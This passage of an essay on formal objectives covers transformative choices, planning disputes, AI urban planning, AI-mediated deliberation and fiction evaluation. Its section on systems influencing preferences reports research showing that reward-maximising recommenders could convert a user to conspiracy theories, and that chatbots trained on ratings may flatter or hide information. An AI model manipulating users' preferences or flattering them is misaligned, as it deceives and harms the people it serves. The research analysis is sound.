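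Paul criticizes choosing to have a child based on what parenthood will feel like. People can still choose rationally on other grounds, as they did when they needed an heir or more workers on the farm. She does not claim that people should avoid having children, or that parents are wrong to be happy.

### Asking people who have done it

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled for over a decade with the question of whether to adopt. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a reply to Paul that several other philosophers have also made. Parents may be unable to convey what parenthood is like, but they can say how much they value it, and the theory needs only the second piece of information. A prospective parent can treat his own future valuation as one more uncertain fact, like next week's weather. Suppose 10% of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12.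 If he has no reason to think he differs from them, his expected value is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If he rates remaining childless at 0, he should not adopt.

Paul looked at real statistics of this kind, and many measures suggested that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average, though one study found that fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not. Her main answer does not depend on these findings. Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, would have to go without one if the statistics showed that childless people were better off, and Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable, would have to have one if they showed the opposite. Each would be choosing rationally only by ignoring her own feelings. In her later book *Transformative Experience*, Paul adds that someone who decides by statistics gives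 up making the decision for herself.

Pettigrew replies that using other people's experience as evidence about one's own values is different from deferring to theirs. This seems right, since a patient who reads how often a drug causes nausea is not letting previous patients make the decision. Deciding which parents to ask is harder. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that the figures for all parents may not hold for adoptive parents, gay parents or parents with little family support, so the resulting probabilities do not amount to knowledge. Pettigrew would include that uncertainty in the calculation. If he is moderately anxious and suspects that anxious parents enjoy parenthood less, he can adjust his probabilities. The estimate becomes rougher but still has some value, so it is hard to accept Paul's claim that a prospective parent cannot determine the value "with any degree of accuracy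 at all". *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, goes further and holds that the novelty of the experience adds nothing to her argument.

Paul suggests that people should ask whether they want to discover what a new kind of life is like, rather than whether they will enjoy it. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out most of what people care about.

Even perfect surveys would fill in only the right-hand column of the table, and would not determine how much that column should count. A parent who rates parenthood at 10 has already been changed by it, so her rating may not be a good guide to how the same life looks to someone who hasn't. Paul mentions sociological evidence that having a child would have a negative value by a person's old preferences, but that the child changes those preferences and the value becomes positive.

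### Learning to love classical music

Some people change their values on purpose. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses an example in an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to care more about classical music. The obvious reason to take the class is that the music is valuable, but the student does not yet see its value, and she would hardly need the class if she did.

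The student might have a more ordinary reason, such as wanting to impress a friend. But then she would be just as happy to learn a few clever remarks about Brahms, which the student Callard has in mind would regard as a failure. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) that people can act on a reason that anticipates a value they cannot yet fully grasp. The student senses that there is more in the music than she can hear. She knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. At first she may also need motives she already has, such as liking the teacher or wanting the coffee she has promised herself for sitting through a symphony. Later the music may hold her attention without them.

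Callard calls this *aspiration* and, in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), distinguishes it from self-cultivation, in which people acquire skills or habits that serve the values they already have. A concert promoter who studies Brahms to sell more tickets is cultivating herself. Aspiration also differs from a change that just happens to someone, because the aspirant works to bring the change about.

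A couple can approach parenthood in this way. They may spend years looking after nieces and nephews, talking to parents and picturing a different life, and go on learning to be parents long after the birth. They can be reasonable throughout without ever knowing exactly what they are aiming for. But parents can't quit the way a student can drop a class that is still boring after a term. Callard's account also doesn't determine which values to aspire to, since another person might aspire just as sincerely to a life of solitude.

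Aspiration is difficult to express as a formal objective because the student cannot write down the ranking of performances she hopes to end up with. If she could already rank them as an experienced listener does, she would have achieved her aim. She can say only that her present ranking needs correcting, and roughly whose judgement she trusts to correct it.

### Weighing present and future selves

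Pettigrew's proposal is for people who can estimate what their later selves will want but don't know how much those wants should count. In a blog post, *Choosing for changing selves I*, he suggests treating oneself as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. The present self decides on behalf of all of them, using its own beliefs about what will happen but a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

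Suppose a woman now rates parenthood 2 and childlessness 6. Her later self will rate parenthood 9 if she has a child, and will still rate childlessness 6 if she does not. We ignore her past selves and give her present self weight w.

| Option | Present self | Later self | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 2 | 9 | 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w |
| Remain childless | 6 | 6 | 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6 |

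Having a child is worth more than remaining childless when 9 − 7w > 6, so w, the weight she gives her present self, must be below 3/7, or about 43%. If she weights the two selves equally, parenthood is worth 5.5 and she should remain childless. If she lowers her present self's weight to 40%, parenthood is worth 6.2 and she should have a child. Her beliefs and both selves' wishes are the same in the two calculations.

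She can also account for what she has learned from other parents. If there is a one-in-three chance that her later self will rate parenthood only 3, the expected rating falls from 9 to 7. Parenthood then scores higher only if w is below 1/5.

The method requires all the ratings to be on one scale. Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Each self can satisfy all the axioms of utility theory, including completeness, without any obvious way to convert one self's units into another's. If the parent's units are worth half as much as the present self's, her 9 counts as only 4.5, and no weight will make parenthood win. Pettigrew also tells the chooser to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will ever care about, so that the answer does not depend on how she divides them up. This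 is difficult for someone who has trouble imagining a parent's life at all.

### What could fix the weights

A case from Pettigrew suggests that it is unwise to count only the present self's preferences, even though that self is the one deciding. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it by then, yet if only his present tastes count, he should pay the £50.

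Counting only the later self's preferences can be much worse. Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives now will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that particular child more than any other she could have had, and be glad she did not wait. Few people would accept her future gladness as a good reason to conceive now.

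Between these extremes, she could weight values by how long she will hold them. A parent's preferences may last forty years, so this would favour having the child in the worked case. Pettigrew prefers to consider how closely the selves are connected, an idea he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two selves are closely connected if they share memories, beliefs and values, or if one made sacrifices that benefit the other. In the worked case, this counts against having the child, because the parent's values are so unlike the present self's. It also creates a bias against transformative choices, since the more a child would change her, the less her later happiness would count.

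Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, and he does not treat connectedness as a formula for setting them. He rejects a requirement to weight all selves equally because it could alienate people from their own decisions. Two women with the same ratings and beliefs could therefore choose differently without either being irrational. The rule gives each woman a formal objective only after she has picked her own weights.

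The question is more pressing when someone else influences the decision. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge people towards choices they would themselves judge good. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a problem that Paul and Sunstein have raised for this test. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the choice afterwards only because her values changed.

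### Systems that influence the preferences they serve

A recommendation system or a chatbot can influence its users repeatedly, and training may reward it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. It replaces the fixed reward function with R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

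In one of their invented examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each showing at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, three showings earn

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

and every further one earns another 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead therefore does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective.

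A designer could instead judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. That protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts out believing in them and later loses interest, the best policy under this objective is to draw him back in. The same objective can also lead a system to change the preferences it is serving. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

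If we judge the system by the person's final preferences, it is free to change them to whatever is easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering the person or hiding information.

They compared eight objectives and found a serious weakness in each. A system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might also have to do nothing, although people use both partly to change.

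Adding θ to the system's record of the situation does not solve the problem. It works for someone tired of curry after lunch, because that person has one set of preferences about whole days of meals. Bob has two sets of preferences that disagree about the same events, so someone must still decide which to use. The numbers don't determine that choice, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many people would want the system to persist.

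These examples show what a system would do if it optimised each objective perfectly, not how often real systems behave this way. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants can reach acceptable compromises, because people generally manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

### An objective for choosing objectives

Bob's assistant gets its objective from its designers. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could produce its own objectives, as people do when they take up the piano or decide to have a baby. He proposes an agent with two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal state. At the upper level, a *subjective function*, which depends on the agent's own condition, determines which goal the agent should pursue next.

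His main candidate is expected prediction error, which favours goals that will turn out better than the agent currently expects. At each step the prediction error is

δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

where R is the reward, γ is the discount on the future and V̂(s) is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from situation s. When the agent adds up the discounted errors over time, each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains, on average, is

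V(s) − V̂(s),

the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it. (The derivation holds the estimate still, or nearly so, while the agent does the sum.)

A goal the agent has already mastered might have a true value of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.9, so it scores 0. An impossible goal also scores 0 if the agent knows it is impossible. A goal with a true value of 0.7 and an estimate of 0.3 scores 0.4, so the agent pursues that one. As the agent learns, the estimate rises to 0.7, the score falls to 0, and the agent moves on. An agent that simply maximised reward would keep choosing the nearest easy goal. Gershman's agent also gains nothing by declaring everything rewarding, because it would then expect rewards everywhere and nothing could exceed its expectations.

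Gershman finds some support for this in human behaviour. In one experiment, children could fetch a pencil within easy reach or one they had to jump for. Most took the easy one when an adult told them to get a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult invited them to play. People also get used to good fortune, which would make sense if they are attracted to improvements on what they expected. Other theories of curiosity and habit could explain much of this evidence, and Gershman says his framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

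The proposal shows how one fixed rule can generate a long series of changing goals, so nobody has to list them in order beforehand. But the agent needs a set of possible goals to choose from and a way to predict where its own estimates are too low, even though they are its best guesses. It also still has a formal objective at a higher level. Gershman notes that the two levels can always be rewritten as a single ordinary problem with a larger description of the situation.

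He gives the decision to have a baby as an example of a radical change in what a person finds rewarding. Yet a parent who cared only about pleasant surprises would lose interest once family life became predictable. Gershman's fuller version avoids this by scoring each goal as

αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂),

so that familiar good things keep some of their appeal. Someone then has to choose α, much as Pettigrew's chooser has to pick her weights. And neither part of the formula asks whether a goal is worth having. One of Gershman's examples of human ambition is a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs, and the formula would rank that project level with raising a child if the values and estimates happened to match.

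## City planning: problems whose goal is in dispute

Residents may want different things for their neighbourhood, and they may not even agree on what is wrong with it. A city planner who decides how much each resident's wishes count can face objections from those residents, whereas a woman deciding whether to have a child can choose for herself how much weight to give her present and future selves.

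In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at Berkeley, called problems of this kind "wicked", meaning tricky rather than immoral. They contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, where it is clear what counts as an answer. They argued that in a society whose members hold different values, there is "nothing like the undisputable public good" for a planner to maximise.

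### Ten properties and one motorway

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. The Embarcadero Freeway is a good example of such a problem. In the 1950s, highway engineers planned a double-deck road along San Francisco's waterfront to connect the Bay Bridge with the Golden Gate Bridge. The first stretch opened in 1959, but that year the city's supervisors, facing public protests, blocked the rest.

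Four of the properties are about defining the problem. It has no definitive formulation, it can be a symptom of another problem, people can explain it in several ways, and nobody can list all the possible solutions. If San Francisco had too little road for its traffic, it needed more lanes. If too many people had to drive to work, it needed trains or homes near offices, and the traffic was a symptom of poor housing policy. Someone who mainly cared about the waterfront might have seen the new road as the problem. Rittel and Webber concluded that planners cannot gather all the facts before looking for a solution, because which facts matter depends on the solution they have in mind.

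A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and no test of a solution is final. In 1986, San Francisco's voters rejected a plan to tear the freeway down. An earthquake damaged it in 1989, and the city began demolishing it in 1991, although merchants in Chinatown feared losing the customers it brought them. Many people now think the open waterfront is a clear improvement, but a merchant who lost business might still disagree.

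The last three properties make it hard to learn by trial and error. Every attempt has lasting consequences, every problem is essentially unique, and planners have "no right to be wrong", because they are responsible for what their plans do to people. Rittel and Webber observed that nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. San Francisco corrected its freeway only after three decades, following an earthquake. Its experience may not apply to a city with different traffic and no other route.

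Some of these difficulties come from a lack of information, and a better traffic forecast would reduce them. But even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the merchants' interests should come before those of the people who wanted a view of the bay.

### Three residents and no ranking

A vote does not always settle such disagreements. Suppose a council can afford only one of a playground, a fire station and a bus lane, and three residents rank them as follows.

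| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Playground | Fire station | Bus lane |
| Ben | Fire station | Bus lane | Playground |
| Carla | Bus lane | Playground | Fire station |

Ana and Carla prefer the playground to the fire station, so it wins that vote two to one. Ana and Ben prefer the fire station to the bus lane, but Ben and Carla prefer the bus lane to the playground. Although each resident ranks the three projects consistently, the majority's preferences form a cycle, so the votes produce no overall ranking.

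If the council holds two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining project, the order of voting decides the result, because the last project to enter wins. The playground wins if the first vote is between the fire station and the bus lane, and the bus lane wins if the first vote is between the playground and the fire station. Such cycles need not be common. If three residents ranked three projects at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%.

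Awarding points avoids cycles, but the group's ranking of two projects can then change when residents only change their opinion of a third. Suppose a project gets two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third. Three of five residents rank the playground first, the fire station second and the bus lane last, while the other two rank the fire station first, the bus lane second and the playground last. The fire station wins by 7 points to the playground's 6. If those two residents then decide that the bus lane is even worse than the playground, the playground wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is better than the fire station.

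In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this sort. He set four conditions:

- The rule must turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how each person ranks those two.
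- No one person's preferences may always determine the group's.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options. Majority voting fails the first, and awarding points fails the third.

There are ways around the theorem. Suppose the council is deciding only how much to spend on a playground, and each resident likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then produces no cycles, and the middle resident's favourite amount can't lose. Residents could also rate each project from 0 to 10 instead of ranking them, and the council could add up the ratings. But Ana's 8 may not mean the same as Ben's, and residents who know the ratings will be added up have a reason to exaggerate.

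Programmable Mutter also uses the example of choosing between a playground and a fire station, and quotes Recht's remark that "we can't optimize a trade-off." Taken literally, the remark is too strong. If someone decides how many extra minutes of waiting for a fire engine a playground is worth, a computer can easily optimise the rest. The difficulty is getting residents to accept that number.

### Why chips were easier than cities

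Recht notes in his book that engineers often compared computer chips to microscopic cities. They did manage to optimise the chips. A chip contains a huge number of small circuits connected by wires. Long wires slow signals and waste power, so total wire length is a reasonable score for a layout. Engineers simplified the task further by building chips from standard cells, ready-made circuits of uniform height that fit together in rows.

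One successful method, simulated annealing, starts with a rough layout and repeatedly tries swapping two cells. It keeps any swap that shortens the wiring. If a swap makes the wiring longer by d, the program keeps it with probability

e^(−d/T),

where T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. When T is 10, a swap that adds 10 units of wire has a 37% chance of surviving. By the time T has fallen to 2, the chance is below 1%. Accepting some bad swaps early on lets the program escape from layouts that no single swap can improve. The resulting chips were faster and could run more demanding layout programs, which helped engineers design still faster chips.

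Recht points out that designers could optimise chips because they sealed them off and controlled everything inside. A standard cell works the same way wherever the program puts it and whichever cells are next to it. Engineers can also simulate thousands of layouts and discard them before manufacturing anything. In a city, however, a family that has to move for a motorway may lose a job or a school, and a new road can attract drivers who used to take the train.

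Chip designers face trade-offs, such as between speed and power use. But one company can decide how much each matters, and a customer who dislikes the result can buy a different chip. Residents who dislike a city plan cannot easily move to another city, but they can vote out the council that chose it.

### Can planners divide the problem up?

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, was more optimistic about problems without a clear formulation. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, also published in 1973, he considered an architect who starts designing a house with no complete list of possible designs and no definite test for a good one. She can break the job into smaller problems, such as the floor plan and the heating, and each becomes structured enough to solve once she applies what she knows about it. Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems,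 and thought a machine could work through an ill-structured one in the same way.

Engineers can plan much of a motorway this way. They can calculate how thick its columns must be without settling whether the road should be built. Simon recognised that people working on the parts of a problem may neglect how those parts affect one another, and that a later decision can undo an earlier one. His architect has a client who can choose between a bigger kitchen and a cheaper house. When the client is a thousand households, breaking the problem into parts does not settle which households should get their way.

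In a passage from *The Sciences of the Artificial* that Programmable Mutter quotes, Simon wrote that designers of systems as complex as cities must give up trying to optimise a supposed utility function. He suggested that variety may be desirable in itself, within satisfactory limits, and that planning could be a creative activity for many members of a community, "if we have wits to organize the process that way." Planners then need not score two neighbourhoods with different styles against each other. But the residents still have to agree on those limits, and a motorway that crosses both neighbourhoods needs a single route.

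Later critics have objected to treating problems as simply wicked or tame. John Alford and Brian Head argued in 2017 that wickedness comes in degrees, depending on how clear the problem and its solution are and how much the people involved disagree. On this view, choosing a site for a fire station is fairly tame, since almost everyone wants fire engines to arrive quickly. Deciding whether to demolish homes for a road is much more wicked. Thinking in degrees seems more useful for judging what machines can do, because a single plan can contain both kinds of decision.

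### Optimising a neighbourhood in Beijing

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, trained an AI system to arrange land uses and roads. They tested it on two existing communities in Beijing, each covering about four square kilometres. The system kept the roads and homes where they were, and decided where to put facilities such as schools, hospitals, offices and parks. At the end of each plan it received the reward

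α × Service + Ecology.

Service measures how many kinds of basic facility residents can reach within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle, which in practice means within 500 metres. Ecology measures the share of the area served by parks and green space. Both range from 0 to 1, and α is the weight given to Service.

Eight experienced planners worked on the same two communities under the same requirements. The system beat all eight on both measures. In one community, its Service score was 13.6% higher than the best planner's and its Ecology score 15.4% higher. It took about two days to train and then less than a second to produce a plan, while the planners took 50 to 100 minutes.

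Zheng and colleagues also showed 100 designers ten pairs of plans, each with one human plan and one AI plan, and asked them to choose between the two without telling them which was which. The designers showed no clear preference in most pairs, but they strongly favoured the AI's plan in two, by 76 votes to 24 and by 85 to 15. So the system's large lead on the two measures usually didn't make other designers prefer its plans.

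The researchers then changed α and the required numbers of facilities and parks to produce plans in different styles. A plan that emphasised services scored 0.71 for Service and 0.60 for Ecology, while a greener plan scored 0.43 and 0.89. Which plan the formula ranks higher depends on α.

| Value of α | Total for the service plan | Total for the green plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.955 | 1.105 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
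| 2 | 2.02 | 1.75 |

The service plan scores best when α is above about 1.04. A parent with small children and a retired couple who walk in the park every day might want different values of α, and the system has no way to choose between them.

The system also receives the required number of each kind of facility as an input. If the council disagrees about whether to build a playground or a fire station, somebody has to settle that before the system starts looking for a site. So in Beijing, the people who set the requirements and the reward had settled the dispute before the optimisation began.

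Zheng and colleagues describe their system as an assistant for planners and acknowledge that real planning involves many parties. Most of their experiments ignored hundreds of practical rules, as well as land ownership, segregation and gentrification. They say the system could handle these by blocking forbidden actions, which would work for a rule that keeps schools off narrow plots. Gentrification is harder because the same rise in property prices can please owners and drive out tenants.

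Newer systems use different objectives. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a language model that recommends what each area should become, and its experiments cover communities in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. It adds up several measures with equal weights, which fixes how much of one is worth giving up for another, even though equal weights may look neutral. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier systems for not planning land use and public transport together. Although such work can make the formula more complete, it cannot show that residents would accept it.

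### Asking people what they can endorse

Another approach is to build the score from the opinions of the people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system whose objective is to write a statement that a group's members will endorse as strongly as possible.

Around five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the participants the highest-ranked statements, which they then rank themselves. They criticise the top statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new statements.

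To combine rankings, the system uses a voting rule such as the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and resolves cycles by overriding the weakest majorities. Arrow's theorem still applies, because a third option can affect the ranking of the other two. For Ana, Ben and Carla, whose majorities are all two to one, the method would return a three-way tie. But the system can also write options that nobody had proposed, such as building the fire station now and reserving land beside it for a playground. A wicked problem has no complete list of solutions, which makes it hard to optimise but leaves room for new options like this one.

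In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine with a human mediator. Each mediator was a participant whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and in this comparison neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism.

In separate experiments with the full procedure, opinions within groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share with unanimous opinions rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions. It seemed to rise when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the benefit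 may come from good mediation rather than anything special about AI.

Many disagreements remained. In 60% of discussions, participants said their view had not changed. When Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

People can also endorse the same statement without agreeing on what to do. In a follow-up discussion, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that common ground may be a statement that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another. The council has money for only one project, and Ana, Ben and Carla could all endorse an accurate description of their disagreement without agreeing on which one to fund.

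The machine's designers also had to choose how to combine people's views. Suppose three residents rate one statement 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first wins if the designers add up the ratings, but the second wins if they try to satisfy the least happy person. An earlier version of the system used ratings in both ways, before the designers switched to rankings. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) includes a deeper objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not regard consensus as the goal of deliberation, so a system that optimises for consensus may interfere with people's freedom to reason together. The designers reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that participants remain free to reject it.

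The Habermas Machine therefore resolved some disagreements by letting participants change their minds and judge the result themselves, which the Beijing system did not attempt. But its designers decided beforehand that success meant endorsement, and no road or budget depended on the outcome. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that people might misrepresent their opinions to influence the result, and ask whether they would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They also worry that a statement meant to please thousands of people could be too bland to be useful. One remedy they suggest for a town of 1,000 is to find common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among groups of ten tables, and finally across the whole town.

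Such a process would still take participants a lot of time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI speeds up the mediator but not the participants, who must still read and write, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. The representatives would have to predict how residents would respond to arguments the residents had never heard. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) keeps residents involved and gives each an AI partner to talk to before they deliberate or vote on a plan. It proposes that cities first test the partner's behaviour and the information supplied with it on real people.

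A formal objective can come out of a public argument. Tessler and colleagues describe how American officials revised the rules for allocating donated kidneys after complaints that the old system was unfair, for example to older patients. Repeated consultations with patients, doctors and others affected led to a formula with ten variables that doctors and patient groups widely praised. A computer can now apply that formula to each new kidney, but it took years to agree on what the formula should count.

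## Fiction writing: judgement without an agreed standard

Readers who disagree about a novel can each buy a different one, whereas a city can build only one road along its waterfront. Readers have therefore never needed a shared formula for literary quality, and nobody has produced one that competent readers accept. Language models can write fiction without such a formula. In several blind tests of short texts, most readers preferred the AI's writing to that of human authors.

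### Why quality has no fixed score

*Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime and became a classic only in the 1920s, about thirty years after his death. Writing teachers also change what they teach. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the critic Mark McGurl's history of American creative-writing programmes. According to McGurl, the programmes' slogan in the 1940s and 1950s was "Show, don't tell", but by the 1970s it was "Find your voice", which is nearly the opposite advice.

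A plot device can also lose its value because writers copy it. In 1926 Agatha Christie published *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, whose narrator turns out to be the murderer. If half of all detective novels ended this way, readers would suspect every narrator and the ending would no longer surprise them. The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky argued in 1917 that people stop noticing what is familiar, and that art works by making it strange again. If he was right, the value of an ending depends partly on what others have already written. A score could account for earlier books, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give surprise, and readers who know different books will find different endings surprising.

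Language models can make a style stale in the same way. In 2026 a critic suggested that parts of a story that had won a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize were typical of ChatGPT. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the author insists the story is his own, and the prize's organisers said they were convinced that the winners had not used AI, according to Scroll.in. The judges had liked the prose, but other readers held it against the story because it reminded them of a chatbot.

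### How far expert judges agree

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a 2024 experiment, experts applied pass/fail tests to 48 stories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists kappas of 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for structure, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme. If half the stories pass a test, two judges who guess at random will agree 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.27 then means that they agree on about 64% of stories, and 0.66 means 83%.

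Other researchers report much more agreement. John Baer, James Kaufman and Claudia Gentile found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories, in a 2004 study that *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes. Teenagers' work probably varies more in quality than published stories do, which makes it easier to rank. But part of the difference may be arithmetic, because studies of this kind usually report the reliability of a whole panel's average. If one judge's ratings have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

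kr / [1 + (k − 1)r],

which rises as the panel grows. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short Persian literary texts for creativity, and their average had a reliability of 0.49. That implies only about 0.16 for one person. Thirty such people would have an average with a reliability of 0.85. A second panel of thirty would then rank the texts in much the same order, even though any two members of either panel would often disagree.

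A stable average is therefore not evidence that judges share a standard. Careful judges can also disagree. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites researchers who argue that low agreement may reflect real differences in how people interpret language.

Professional judges also choose their own criteria. The novelist Rebecca Makkai writes that members of prize juries often define their criteria during the process, and might vote for the book that affected them most. In 1975 the writer Chuck Ross retyped *Steps*, Jerzy Kosinski's prize-winning novel, and sent it to publishers under a pseudonym. Editors at Houghton Mifflin admired the style but turned it down. Publishers must also consider what will sell, so the rejection does not prove that the editors disagreed with the prize jury, but it does show that a text's merit alone does little to determine whether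 it is published.

### What developers use instead

Developers have found several substitutes for a definition of quality. The simplest is imitation, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in existing texts. Developers can then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection, such as one novelist's complete works.

They can also ask people which of two texts is better and turn the answers into scores. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If text A has score a and text B has score b, the probability that a reader prefers A is

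P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If a is 1.2 and b is 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. Developers work in reverse, collecting thousands of choices and training a *preference model* to give texts the scores that make those choices most probable. If readers chose A over B 69 times out of 100, the best-fitting difference is ln(69/31) = 0.8. The language model then writes new texts, and training reinforces those that the preference model scores highly. Elo ratings, which began in chess and now appear in writing benchmarks, use the same formula on a different scale.

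Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers sometimes write a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as whether the dialogue reveals character, and have another language model mark each story against it. This makes the standard explicit, but the marks still vary. The evaluation in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) collects seven times the usual number of verdicts and averages them. According to the paper, averaging removes a judge's random variation but not genuine ambiguity, and the "true" order of quality is not always well defined.

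Rubrics also fix in advance what can count as a merit. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes Zou and Xu (2026), who object that good creative work can be valuable in ways the evaluator never anticipated. For example, a 1925 rubric for detective novels might well have penalized a narrator who conceals the crime.

### Readers with opposite tastes

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each text one score for all readers. Suppose half the readers like spare prose and half like ornate prose, and a language model can write a scene in a spare, ornate or in-between style. For readers who like spare prose, the three versions score 2, −2 and 1, respectively. For readers who like ornate prose, they score −2, 2 and 1. The formula then predicts these choices.

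| Choice | Readers who like spare prose | Readers who like ornate prose | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-between over spare | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| In-between over ornate | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| Spare over ornate | 98% | 2% | 50% |

A preference model trained only on the last column will give the spare and ornate versions equal scores and the in-between version a score 0.45 higher. These scores match the pooled figures exactly, so comparing the two will not reveal a problem. Yet the in-between version is neither group's favourite, and no reader ranks the three versions in this order. A language model trained to maximise the score will write every scene in the in-between style.

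Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate preference model for each group, much as publishers keep separate lists for thrillers and poetry. But they have to know which group a reader belongs to, and tastes do not divide as neatly as in the example, since the same reader may want spare dialogue and ornate descriptions of landscapes.

### Trained writers against language models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with 28 writers, nearly all of them students in leading American graduate writing programmes. The writers and models received the same prompts, each with 20 excerpts from a well-known author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage by that author. They had to write the summarised passage in that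 style, in at most 450 words. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Cormac McCarthy.

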